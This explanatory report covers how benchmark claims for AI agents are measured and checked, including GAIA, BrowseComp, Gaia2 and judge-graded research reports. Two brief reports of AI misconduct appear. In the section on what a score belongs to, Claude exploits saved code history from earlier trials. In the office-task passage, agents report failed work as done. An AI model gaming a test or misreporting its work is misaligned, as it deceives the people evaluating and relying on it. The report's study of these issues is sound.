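# Verifying performance claims for general-purpose AI agents

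## What does it mean to say that one AI agent outperforms another?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take many steps and use tools to finish a task. General-purpose agents search the web, read documents, run code and operate other programs. A deep-research agent searches many sources over many steps and returns either an answer or a report with citations. Developers compare such agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method. Two well-known benchmarks, GAIA and BrowseComp, consist of questions with short, checkable answers. When a developer announces that its agent outperforms a rival, the evidence is typically a benchmark score for each agent. The developer has often measured at least its own agent's score, which is then called self-reported.

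This kind of testing has few settled rules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". People also disagree about the vocabulary. At a 2026 machine-learning conference, a staff member of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, heard many conflicting explanations of the words "harness" and "scaffold". This prompted a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

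### One question, from prompt to grade

In an invented benchmark question, an agent must name the first station to close on the Velden branch, a fictional railway, and say how many passengers used that station in its last full year. The correct answer, which is hidden from the agent, is Ostrum, with 4,112 passengers.

The test runner, a program that belongs to the tester, starts the agent, gives it the question and begins recording. It is easy to confuse with the harness, the part of the agent's software that surrounds the model and sets its tools, memory, prompts and control loop.

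The harness assembles the model's first input from standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the question. The model is a language model that only takes in text and produces text, and nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the harness includes it in the input. The model cannot open a web page, but it can write a request, in a format the harness recognizes, for a search on "Velden branch station closures". The harness sends the search to a search engine and adds the results to the model's next input, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. The model then outputs a request to fetch one of those pages, and the harness adds the text of the page too. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this procedure to three actions (search, fetch and stop), with the agent alternating between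 the first two until it chooses to stop.

The first page the agent opens, a local history site, mentions Ostrum but has no passenger figures. The second blocks automated visitors, and the harness may try again, pass an error message to the model or give up, depending on how its developers wrote it. After thirty steps, the accumulated text is longer than the model can take in at once, so the harness replaces the older pages with summaries. If a summary omits the name Ostrum, the agent may have to find it again. Eventually the agent finds the figure 4,112 in a scanned annual report, and the model outputs an answer and stops.

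The test runner passes that answer to a grader, which is whatever decides whether the answer is right. A grader can be a line of code that compares two strings, a person, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another system's output. When a task requires the agent to change something in the world, its closing message is poor evidence that the change happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

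The test runner then does the same with every other question. One pass through all the benchmark's questions is called a run, and the full record of its model calls, tool calls and results is called the trace. The score is usually the share of questions the agent got right.

If the question had been why the Velden branch closed, the agent would have followed the same loop but produced a report of several pages, with no single string to compare. Yu and colleagues use "deep research" only for that kind of work and call the search for a specific fact "deep search". Both use the same three actions, so "deep-research agent" can refer to an agent that does either. Other terms also vary in the literature. Many authors write "scaffold" for harness, and Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the test runner and "trial" for a single attempt at a task.

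### What the score belongs to

At least eight things affected the grade for the railway question, and a change in any of them could have turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse.

| Part of the claim | A change that could alter the result |
|---|---|
| Model | A higher reasoning setting leads to one more search, which finds the annual report |
| Harness | It gives up at the first blocked page |
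| Tools | The agent has no way to read scanned documents |
| Task set | The benchmark has fewer questions that depend on archives |
| Environment | The archive's website is offline that day |
| Budget | The time limit falls before the thirtieth step |
| Number of attempts | The agent gets credit if any one of five attempts succeeds |
| Grader | It accepts "about 4,100" |

A model's name does not fully identify it, because many models run at several levels of reasoning effort. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two different models. The harness also combines many design decisions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists how it builds the model's input, calls tools, interprets the model's output, retries after errors, summarizes and stops, and points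 out that published scores are typically reported with the model but without these decisions.

The environment includes whatever earlier attempts left behind. In some internal tests, Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the saved history of code changes from previous trials. Graders can also lower scores unfairly. The same guide describes one that penalized the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

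An agent's budget affects what its score means as well as how high it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that if an agent was still improving as the budget grew, evaluators describe its score as performance under a particular harness and budget, not as the limit of what the system can do.

The effect of one part of an agent can depend on the others, so one cannot measure each part separately and add up the results. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent four scientific tasks and varied five things in every combination: the information in its instructions, its reasoning, how firmly the prompt told it to check its work, its time limit and the size of its model. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Users choose many of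 these settings each time they use an agent, so a score from one configuration may not predict the results another user will get.

*The Open Agent Leaderboard* ranks combinations of agent software and model on six benchmarks. In one published ranking, the top three entries all used Claude Opus 4.5 with different agent software. Their average success rates were 73%, 67% and 66%, and their average costs per task were $8.54, $8.03 and $4.39. Any of those three success rates could have been reported as the performance of Claude Opus 4.5.

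A complete performance claim specifies the agents and the test conditions. For example, agent A, a specific version of a model at a specific reasoning setting, running in a specific version of a harness with specific tools, solved more of a given set of 100 questions than agent B did. Both agents had one attempt at each question, a twenty-minute limit, access to the live web in a given week, and the same grader. The shorter claim "A outperforms B" omits these details. That is harmless if the result would hold when the omitted conditions change, but finding out whether it would requires testing beyond the original score.

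### Claims about models and claims about products

A claim that one AI agent outperforms another can compare two models or two products, and the two comparisons need different tests. For a controlled comparison, OpenAI recommends holding the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and running both systems in a shared harness, or in a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen beforehand. To find out how well a system can do, an evaluator should instead give it the strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably choose. If two systems each get their own best setup, the report should label the result a system-to-system comparison.

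Both designs are legitimate, but their results are not interchangeable. If a developer tests its new model in its own polished harness and compares the score with a rival model's score from a bare one, the gap may reflect a real difference between the two agents, but it is weak evidence about the two models. Even a shared harness may happen to suit one model better, and the resulting ranking strictly holds only for that harness.

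Hardy and colleagues put numbers on the difference between the two kinds of claim. They used a reliability coefficient of the form

reliability = σ²(signal) / (σ²(signal) + σ²(noise)),

where the signal is the variance that comes from lasting differences between the things on the list, and the noise is the variance from everything else that could reorder them. A value of 1 means that the order would hold up perfectly under new conditions of the intended kind. They applied this to existing results from 22 agent benchmarks. When the things on the list were fixed pairs of model and harness, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. When the things on the list were models, and the order was supposed to hold across harnesses, it was between 0.15 and 0.84.

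How well a leaderboard supports the claim that one agent outperforms another depends partly on what counts as noise. Suppose a model works unusually well with one particular harness. This is part of what makes the agent good for a buyer choosing a complete agent, but it is an accident of the test for a researcher ranking models. The same leaderboard can therefore be good evidence for the buyer and poor evidence for the researcher.

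Claims about products have a different weakness, because a product's name does not specify which model it runs on. OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT in February 2025. According to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company later added a lighter version, based on a version of o4-mini, and automatically switched users to it when they reached their limit for the full one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reports that the company moved the feature from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2 in February 2026. OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, promises "the latest models" and says users can pick an older one. A score for "ChatGPT deep research" without a date and a mode could therefore refer to several different agents.

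Harnesses also change without changing their names. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, therefore tests models in its own plain harness instead of a commercial one, because nobody could reproduce a score from a commercial product after its next update. The drawback is that the scores describe an agent that few customers use.

### Three ways to check a claim

Suppose a developer reports that its agent solved 62 of 100 questions like the railway one, and that a rival's agent solved 55. An outsider could recompute the scores from saved answers, rerun the agents on the same questions, or try both agents on new questions. The usual scientific terms for these checks are defined inconsistently, so plain descriptions are safer. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in *New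 Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). Under the current definitions, a different team has reproduced a result if it gets the same result with the original authors' materials. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) ties reproducibility to the same input data and code, and replicability to studies that each obtain their own data. Rerunning an agent uses the original software but produces new answers, so it looks like reproduction under the ACM's definition and something closer to replication under the National Academies'.

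To recompute the score, the outsider applies the grader to the 200 saved answers and counts the correct ones. This takes little work and can expose arithmetic errors, questions missing from the total, and answers that the grader should have rejected, such as one that names Ostrum but gives the wrong passenger figure. If the grader is a judge model, the count may shift slightly even when nobody made a mistake, because a judge model does not always return the same verdict on the same answer. Recomputing cannot establish where the answers came from. A developer could have picked the best of several runs, or used a harness that it does not sell, and the recomputed score would still match the reported one.

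The outsider now gives both agents the same 100 questions and collects new answers. An independent rerun tests whether an agent produces results like the published ones when someone other than the developer operates it. The outsider must use the same agent that produced the published results, which is hard to ensure. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists what evaluators should hold fixed: versions of the model and the system, tools, permissions, resource limits, the software container, and the state to which everything resets between attempts. It also calls for an identifier that links each prompt to its output, trace, score and configuration, so that a later reader can find out why a score changed.

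Even then, the numbers will rarely match exactly. Wiedmann and colleagues found that rerunning the same configuration often changed whether the agent finished at all. If the developer reported 62 and the rerun yields 59, the difference may be due to chance. A score of 40 would mean that something is different, but finding the cause would take more than the score. The developer may have erred, the product may have changed, or the archive with the annual report may have gone offline. The National Academies note that a failure to replicate does not necessarily mean that anything was wrong with the original study, and that finding the reason takes further work.

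**Testing on new tasks.** Most readers of a benchmark score want to know whether the agent is better at questions like the Velden branch one, not just at that question. A 2026 NIST publication on the statistics of AI testing, summarized in NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark could have contained a different hundred questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

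One can estimate generalized accuracy from the existing questions by assuming they are a fair sample of the wider universe of questions. Writing new questions tests that assumption. If the developer spent months adjusting its harness until it did well on the original hundred, a rerun would confirm the 62, but only new questions about other railways (or about hospitals, or court cases) would show how much of the lead was specific to the original set. How far the conclusion reaches depends on what the new questions cover, since success on more railway questions is little evidence of success on court cases.

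A good result on one check does not guarantee a good result on the others. The 62 could be a miscount even if the agent is better than its rival on nearly everything. Or the count could be right and the rerun could give a similar score, but the lead could still disappear on the next hundred questions. The developer's statement about the benchmark would then remain true, but a customer who took it as a statement about research in general would be mistaken.

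## How are benchmarks for general AI assistants built?

How far a lead on one benchmark carries over to other work depends on how its questions were written, which drafts were discarded and what counts as a correct answer. GAIA, BrowseComp and Gaia2 differ considerably in these respects.

### GAIA

In 2023, researchers usually made benchmarks harder by choosing tasks that are harder for people, such as law or science exams, but language models were soon passing those. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) instead designed *GAIA* around questions that people find simple but tedious, where a system has to get many small steps right and anyone can check the answer quickly.

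The authors wrote a first batch of questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators, who wrote more. Except for puzzles, each annotator's question had to start from a source that was unlikely to disappear, such as a Wikipedia page, or come with the evidence in an attached file. The answer had to be a number or a few words, stay the same over time, and not appear in plain text anywhere on the internet.

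One published question is about a clinical trial of the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, from January to May 2018. The agent has to give the trial's actual enrollment, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The annotator who wrote it recorded the route to the answer:

1. Search Google for "nih" and open the NIH site.
2. Search the site for "h pylori acne" and choose the clinical trials section from a menu.
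3. Open the matching trial and check that its dates are January to May 2018.
4. Switch to the tabular view and scroll down to "Actual Enrollment", which is 90.

The annotator reported that this took eight steps, one tool (a web browser) and eight minutes. Most of the wording is there to exclude other answers. The dates identify one trial, "actual" rules out a planned figure, and the mention of the NIH site makes its figure the correct one if a journal article gives a different number. The annotators also seem not to have applied the plain-text rule strictly, since the number 90 appears in a table on a public page.

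Two new annotators independently answered each draft question to check for ambiguity. If their answers matched the question writer's, the question stayed. Otherwise, the authors checked for annotator error, then repaired or dropped the question. Of 623 drafts, 68% were sound as written, but only 47% of the hardest ones were. A typical flaw was failing to specify which version of a web page the question referred to. This is why a published question about the butterfat in a pint of ice cream refers to the federal standards as Wikipedia reported them in 2020. Each question took about two hours of annotators' time, including validation and repairs.

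GAIA's human baseline of 92% comes from the same exercise and is the share of the new annotators' answers to valid questions that were correct. A question counted as valid if both new annotators matched the original answer, or if one did and the other had made a mistake. At least one of the two was therefore right on every question counted, so the baseline could not have fallen below 50% however hard the questions were. The 92% is still decent evidence that the questions are easy for people, but this selection gives humans an advantage that agents don't get.

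GAIA sorts its questions into three levels by the number of steps and tools the annotators needed. The 146 questions at Level 1 usually take at most one tool and no more than five steps. The 245 at Level 2 take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and the 75 at Level 3 can take any number of either. These definitions are applied loosely, and the *H. pylori* question is at Level 1 even though it has eight steps. An agent also doesn't have to follow the same steps as a person. If it had direct access to the trials database, it might need only one.

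Some questions come with an image, a spreadsheet, a PDF or a recording. In one, the agent gets a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and has to total the food sales, excluding drinks. It has to notice that one of the columns is soda and return $89,706.00.

**Scoring.** GAIA has 466 questions. Of these, 166 are published with their answers for developers to practice on, and the other 300 are used for a public ranking, with the answers withheld. (Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* page, which describes tests by outsiders, counts 165 public questions.) The grader is a short program that tidies the agent's answer according to its type (number, text or list) and checks it against the reference. A standard prompt tells the agent how to format its answer, for instance without units or abbreviations. One Level 3 question requires commas as thousands separators, but its published reference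 answer is "White; 5876". Without the tidying, the grader would reject a correct answer that followed the instructions.

The 2023 results were lopsided:

| Tested in 2023 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, an early agent, running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
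| First page of search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

Even the best machine score, from GPT-4 with plugins, overstated the system's performance. Mialon and colleagues chose the plugins by hand according to what each question seemed to need, and the available plugins kept changing. They described the score as an estimate of GPT-4's potential rather than an easily reproducible result.

### BrowseComp

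A patient person can answer most of GAIA's questions. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions that are hard for nearly everyone, although the answers are just as short. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a later benchmark paper that reviews earlier ones, BrowseComp's question writers started from a known fact and added conditions until, as far as they could tell, only that fact satisfied all of them.

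A writer who started from Ostrum, the invented railway station, might ask which station closed in the 1960s, served a village with a paper mill, had fewer than 5,000 passengers in its last full year, and stood on a line whose builders went bankrupt before it opened. Someone who already suspects Ostrum can check the four conditions in a few minutes, but finding it from the question alone may require going through thousands of closed stations.

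The writers then checked that each question was hard enough by confirming that up to five simple searches did not directly reveal the answer and that leading models of the time, including OpenAI's own deep-research agent, failed to find it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions. This kind of filtering makes early scores low by design. It is also slightly unfair to the models used as the filter, because the benchmark includes only questions that those models failed at least once.

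BrowseComp also included a trial with people, and *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed its design for a newer set of similar questions. In the newer trial, six people each got 100 questions, a web browser, no AI assistant and up to two hours per question. They solved 22% and gave up on the rest. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), another successor, gives a rough indication of how hard the original questions are for people. It screened professional annotators on ten BrowseComp questions each, and they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. Annotators passed if they answered at least two of the ten correctly.

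Beating humans on GAIA means making fewer mistakes than a careful person with a browser, while beating them on BrowseComp means finding information that most people would give up looking for. An agent may do the latter mainly by reading far more pages in the same time.

A question written backwards from its answer may have other correct answers that the writer doesn't know about. The writer of the Ostrum question knows that Ostrum fits, but confirming that nothing else fits would mean checking every other closed station, which is the same search that makes the question hard. If a second station also had a paper mill and a bankrupt builder, it would be just as good an answer, but the grader would mark it wrong. GAIA could test for ambiguity by having two more people answer each question, but that works badly when most people who try a question give up.

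Later researchers have tried other checks. Wang and colleagues had six models answer each question three times, and discarded the question if more than 80% of the 18 answers were the same wrong answer. This catches a rival answer that nearly every model finds, but misses one that appears in ten of the 18 attempts. Human reviewers then reviewed 400 of the remaining questions with their evidence, and found that 90.8% were unambiguous and consistent with it. *LiveBrowseComp* used models only to suggest candidate answers, and had people check each candidate against every condition.

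The most thorough check of BrowseComp's answers was a by-product of *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project to attach supporting documents to every question, because OpenAI had published only questions and answers. The team gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model and had it look for evidence online. For 1,005 questions, o3 produced a full set of pages that the team could download. Fourteen students then checked whether the pages supported every clue, and searched for at least 20 more minutes when the pages fell short. After more than 400 hours of work, 830 questions had passed. Most of the other 175 failed because nobody could assemble enough evidence in a reasonable time. This does not prove that their answers are wrong, since pages may have gone offline or the students may have stopped searching too soon. Still, people who already knew the official answer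 could not confirm it for about one question in six.

BrowseComp's grading is also a little looser than GAIA's. A judge model compares the agent's final answer with the reference answer, so a paraphrase or a different date format can pass.

### What short answers leave out, and what Gaia2 adds

Short answers make all of this practical, because a program or a judge model can grade a thousand of them in minutes, and two graders will rarely disagree about whether one is correct. But they also limit the benchmark to work that ends in such an answer. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that some GAIA questions seem unnatural because they contain so much detail, which is there only to force a single answer. A real user would ask something vaguer. GAIA also doesn't measure whether an assistant cites its sources or picks the most trustworthy one, as a good assistant would. It ignores the route to the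 answer, so an agent that guesses the right answer gets the same credit as one that finds it. All the questions are in English, and they require agents only to look things up, never to post a comment, upload a file or book a meeting.

Written reports need a different kind of grading from actions. To test actions, a tester can build a simulated environment where mistakes do no harm. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar, contacts and a taxi service, and fills it with invented but consistent data for ten different users. The agent has 101 tools for operating the apps. The benchmark has 800 scenarios written by people and 320 more made by altering some of these. In one set of alterations, tools fail at random and irrelevant emails arrive. In another, the agent cannot operate some apps directly and has to negotiate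 with other agents that control them.

The largest change from GAIA is that simulated time in Gaia2 keeps passing while the model is thinking. In most earlier test environments, nothing happens until the agent acts. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software underneath Gaia2, gives the example of VendingBench, where time advances only when the agent does something and new events arrive in a batch each simulated morning. One Gaia2 task is to message the colleagues the user is meeting that day, ask who is ordering the cab, and order one if nobody replies within three minutes. An agent that reasons for ten minutes before its next action fails this task, regardless of how good its reasoning is.

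Some of the results reversed on time-sensitive tasks. GPT-5 solved 69.2% of the plain multi-step tasks at high reasoning effort and 31.9% at minimal effort, but on the time-sensitive tasks it solved none at high effort and 5.2% at minimal effort. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the model's thinking time, the high-effort score rose from zero to 34.4%. Many of the failures were therefore due to slowness, so running the same agent on a faster server could raise its score.

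Gaia2 has no final answer to compare, so its grader checks the agent's actions. The agent can read freely without penalty, but every action that changes something, such as sending a message or moving an appointment, must match a list that the scenario's author prepared, with the right content, in a permissible order and at about the right time. The grader compares fixed items like contact identifiers exactly and uses a judge model for free text. It agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 traces. A judge model alone agreed on 72%, and only about half of the traces it accepted were successes.

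This approach also has drawbacks. The number of actions has to match the list, so an agent can fail a scenario by sending an extra message that a real user might have welcomed. A simulated phone is also tidier than a real one. The GAIA paper had warned that a closed environment may measure how well an assistant has learned particular tools instead of how well it copes with the real world. Two of that paper's authors, Grégoire Mialon and Thomas Scialom, later worked on Gaia2. The warning still applies, but it is hard to see how else to test actions repeatedly without letting agents act on other people's websites and inboxes.

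### The latest scores

In June 2026, the *GAIA Leaderboard*, the public ranking on the questions with withheld answers, included an agent from CustomGPT.ai that scored 93.36%. The agent combines GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and two smaller models. It scored 97.85% at Level 1, 91.82% at Level 2 and 87.76% at Level 3. These scores are about four points above those of the 2023 annotators at Level 1 and within half a point of them at Levels 2 and 3. The leaderboard's maintainers have closed the companion ranking on the public questions as "no longer informative".

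Princeton University's *Benchmark* page lists GAIA results for fifteen agents that the university tested itself, and the highest is 79.2%. These are different agents, so the gap does not discredit the 93% record, but someone choosing an ordinary agent should not assume it will score that high.

BrowseComp scores passed 90% by autumn 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists these:

| Model | BrowseComp score, as listed by OpenAI |
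|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

Each figure is the model's best result at any effort setting. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer Anthropic model that appears elsewhere in the same comparison, has no entry.

Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* has far fewer high scores. GPT-5 at high effort leads with an average of 42.1% across all seven kinds of task. But the scores are self-reported, and in June 2026 the newest entry was from September 2025. The low scores show that Gaia2 was hard for the models of 2025, not that it is hard for current ones.

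### When scores approach the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. Two agents' scores can differ only because of questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the agents score *a* and *b* percent, such questions make up at most (100 − *a*) + (100 − *b*) percent of the benchmark. This limit is 100% for two agents that each score 50%, but only 17.7% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp. Their scores differ by 0.7 points, or about nine of the 1,266 questions.

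Nine questions is few enough for mistakes in the answer key to matter. Suppose that 5% of BrowseComp's reference answers, or about 63, were wrong or not unique. (The true share is unknown.) An agent that always gave a true and complete answer could then expect to score about 95%. GPT-6 Astra missed about 108 questions, so more than half of its apparent failures could be faults in the benchmark. The order of the top models might depend on which of them happened to match the key on the faulty questions. A score above 95% would suggest that the agent had seen the reference answers, because it could hardly reproduce wrong ones that often otherwise.

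Scores on a saturated benchmark still separate strong search agents from weak ones, such as an agent that scores 91% from one that scores 60%. But they can no longer support the claim developers most like to make, that their agent is better than the one ranked just below it.

One remedy is to write harder questions, but they can be too hard. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a multilingual successor with 423 questions, 244 had no recorded correct answer from any of five models using their developers' own search tools. Like questions that every model solves, these don't help rank the five models, which leaves 179 questions for now. The 244 may become useful as agents improve if their reference answers are right, but this is difficult to confirm when no model has solved the question.

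Another remedy is to write new questions about recent events. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before it was built. Agents scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower on it than on BrowseComp, although the two took people about the same effort. A model's rank on existing benchmarks also did not reliably predict its performance on LiveBrowseComp. This is partly because the models already knew a lot about the older questions. On the questions that Wang and colleagues built around facts from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with search tools, which left plenty of room for a better agent to score higher.

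Some kinds of work may have no useful harder version. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark of 52 office tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) explains why the company published its findings instead of a ranking. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and the company found no fair way to make the tasks harder that would separate the top models at using a browser. The agents lost the remaining points mostly by misreading the screen, and they usually reported the work as done anyway. Cost still varied a great deal. With code tools instead of the browser, the top models scored about two points higher for a third to a half of the price.

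## How are long research reports graded, and can the grades be trusted?

Two good reports on the same question, such as why the Velden branch closed, may share almost no sentences, so a grader has to read and judge each one. This is slow for people. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a benchmark of investment reports, each annotator took roughly tens of hours to grade one report. Benchmarks for reports therefore use models as judges, and they differ mainly in what the judge has to decide.

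Grading a long report with one overall rating works badly. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) tried a scale from 0 to 10, and even the best judge models agreed with people less than 60% of the time. Once a model had judged a report well written, it rarely checked for errors. Benchmark designers therefore break the grade into smaller decisions.

### Rubrics and lists of claims

A rubric is a list of things that a good report should do or avoid. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, has 100 tasks with an average of 39 criteria each. About half the criteria concern facts, and the rest concern analysis, presentation and citations. The judge decides whether the report meets each one. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes a fault, and the score is

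score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights),

with anything below zero counted as zero. Here is an invented rubric for the Velden question, applied to an invented report:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that buses took the branch's passengers | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that the paper mill's closure ended the freight traffic | +10 | No |
| Mentions the cost of repairing the bridge | +5 | Yes |
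| Cites the railway's annual report for passenger numbers | +5 | Yes |
| Blames a flood that never happened | −10 | Yes |

The weights of the criteria met add up to 10 and the positive weights to 30, so the report scores 33%. DRACO also reports an unweighted pass rate, the share of criteria on which the report did the right thing. Here that is three out of five, or 60%. Both numbers come from the same verdicts, so a reader needs to know which one a developer is quoting.

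The other approach grades the claims and ignores the prose. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, built LiveDRBench, a set of 100 tasks whose answers are lists, such as all the films that meet certain conditions. Suppose the answer key for the Velden question has four causes: buses, the mill, the bridge and the end of a subsidy. The report lists three: buses, the bridge and the flood. Its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, is 2/3. Its recall, the share of the key's causes that it includes, is 2/4. The usual summary of the two is their harmonic mean, F1, which is 0.57 here.

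LiveDRBench also grades the details that support each claim, and a correct claim gets no credit if all its supporting details are wrong. If the report took the bridge costs from the wrong document, only the claim about buses would count. Precision would fall to 1/3, recall to 1/4 and F1 to 0.29. This rule makes a large difference on real tasks. When OpenAI's deep-research agent had to identify a material from its measured properties and name the paper that reported them, its F1 was 0.50 for the material and 0.74 for the paper, but 0.31 for getting both right.

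Grading claims requires a complete answer key, which is hard to write for an open question. Java and colleagues read every claim from every system they tested and added the correct ones to the key. That was fair to those systems, but an agent tested later could lose points for a correct claim that nobody had found before.

*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the report with a table. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent answers eight questions about each of eight companies or other entities, which makes 6,400 cells to grade separately across the benchmark. In some cells the correct answer is that the figure is not available, and any precise number scores zero. This is a good test of whether an agent makes up numbers, but not of whether it can write a useful report.

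### Reference reports, citations and preferences

Judge models tend to give high scores to any report they see on its own. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, therefore have the judge score each report next to a reference report on the same task. Their benchmark has 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. For each task, the judge model writes the criteria, sets their weights and scores both reports. The final score is

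score = (report's points) / (report's points + reference's points),

so a report as good as the reference gets 50%. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 48.9%, OpenAI's agent 47.0%, Perplexity's 42.3% and Grok's 40.2%.

The winner, Gemini Deep Research, had also written the reference reports, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini Deep Research might therefore have gained from resembling the references or from sharing a developer with the judge, and its lead of 1.9 points is too small to dismiss either possibility. Du and colleagues tried three judges from other companies, which agreed with human experts almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Using one of them would have removed any advantage from the shared developer, but not from resembling the references.

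Another method is to check the citations. The judge extracts each statement that has a citation, fetches the cited page and decides whether the page supports the statement. In DeepResearch Bench, 90% of Perplexity's citations passed, compared with 81% of Gemini's. But Gemini's reports averaged 111 supported citations and Perplexity's averaged 31, so the ranking depends on whether a reader cares more about reliability or quantity.

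This check misses statements with no citation, so *LiveResearchBench* grades those separately. OpenAI's o3 deep-research agent scored 85 out of 100 for covering what the question asked, but only 31 for citing sources for its claims. The benchmark also counts citation errors by type. On market-analysis tasks, GPT-5 with web search averaged 44 unsupported claims and 21 dead or irrelevant links per report.

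The last method is to compare two reports and pick the better one. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automated this as a tournament between six agents on 30 topics. Gemini 3 Pro writes a question from fresh web pages, along with a checklist of facts. It then compares two agents' answers, first on the checklist and then on presentation and helpfulness. If neither agent clearly wins, it asks a follow-up question, often aimed at the trailing agent's weakness.

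The resulting order matched a public leaderboard based on human votes, except that two adjacent agents were swapped, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. Five of the six agents were within 17 rating points of each other on the human leaderboard, and on the usual rating scale a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. Voters barely preferred any of these five agents over the others, so reproducing their order is weak evidence that the grader works. Gao and colleagues also report that some other benchmarks correlate negatively with the human votes, including LiveResearchBench at −0.63, but that figure comes from only four agents.

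Human votes are also a questionable standard for judging research. In the swapped pair, people preferred Claude Opus 4.1 to Perplexity's agent, while the examiner preferred Perplexity's. Gao and colleagues suggest that Claude's better writing swayed the voters, while the examiner penalized invented numbers that people may have overlooked. If so, the examiner was right to disagree with the voters.

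### Do judge models agree with people?

The five benchmarks support their graders with very different evidence:

| Benchmark | Main method | Judge | Reported agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench* | Comparison with a reference report | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% of choices between two reports |
| *LiveResearchBench* | Checklists, error counts and paired comparisons | Average of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 | 82% to 100%, depending on the measure |
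| LiveDRBench | Precision and recall of claims | GPT-4o | Scores close to those from manual grading |
| *DRACO* | Weighted rubrics | Gemini 3 Pro | Internal study, no figures given |
| *DR-Arena* | Head-to-head matches | Gemini 3 Pro | Kappa of 0.91 |

(Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

The 71% may be the most informative result in the table, even though it looks like the worst. Experts in the relevant field scored reports from four agents on 50 tasks without seeing the judge's scores, and they agreed with each other only 68% of the time. When the judge was simply asked for a score, without the reference report and criteria, it agreed with the experts 59% of the time. Adding them raised that to 71%, about the same as the agreement between experts.

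The better judge models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of choices between research reports, while the experts agreed with each other on 58%, although it used only ten pairs of reports. *InsightPro* (2026), which used research ideas instead of reports, found a correlation of 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra's scores and the experts' scores, and 0.57 between the scores of different experts. A judge model can evidently replace one expert without much loss, but one expert isn't a very reliable grader of this kind of work.

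Averaging over many reports helps because some disagreements cancel out. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that expert preferences are better suited to ranking systems than to validating the grade of a single report. Their experts ranked three reports at a time, with ties allowed, and agreed on 55% of comparisons. But agreement on averages can also make a grader look too good. In DeepResearch Bench, the correlation between the judge's average scores and the experts' was above 0.99. The plain request also reached 0.99, despite doing much worse on individual pairs. Even a mediocre grader can reach that correlation when there are only four agents to rank.

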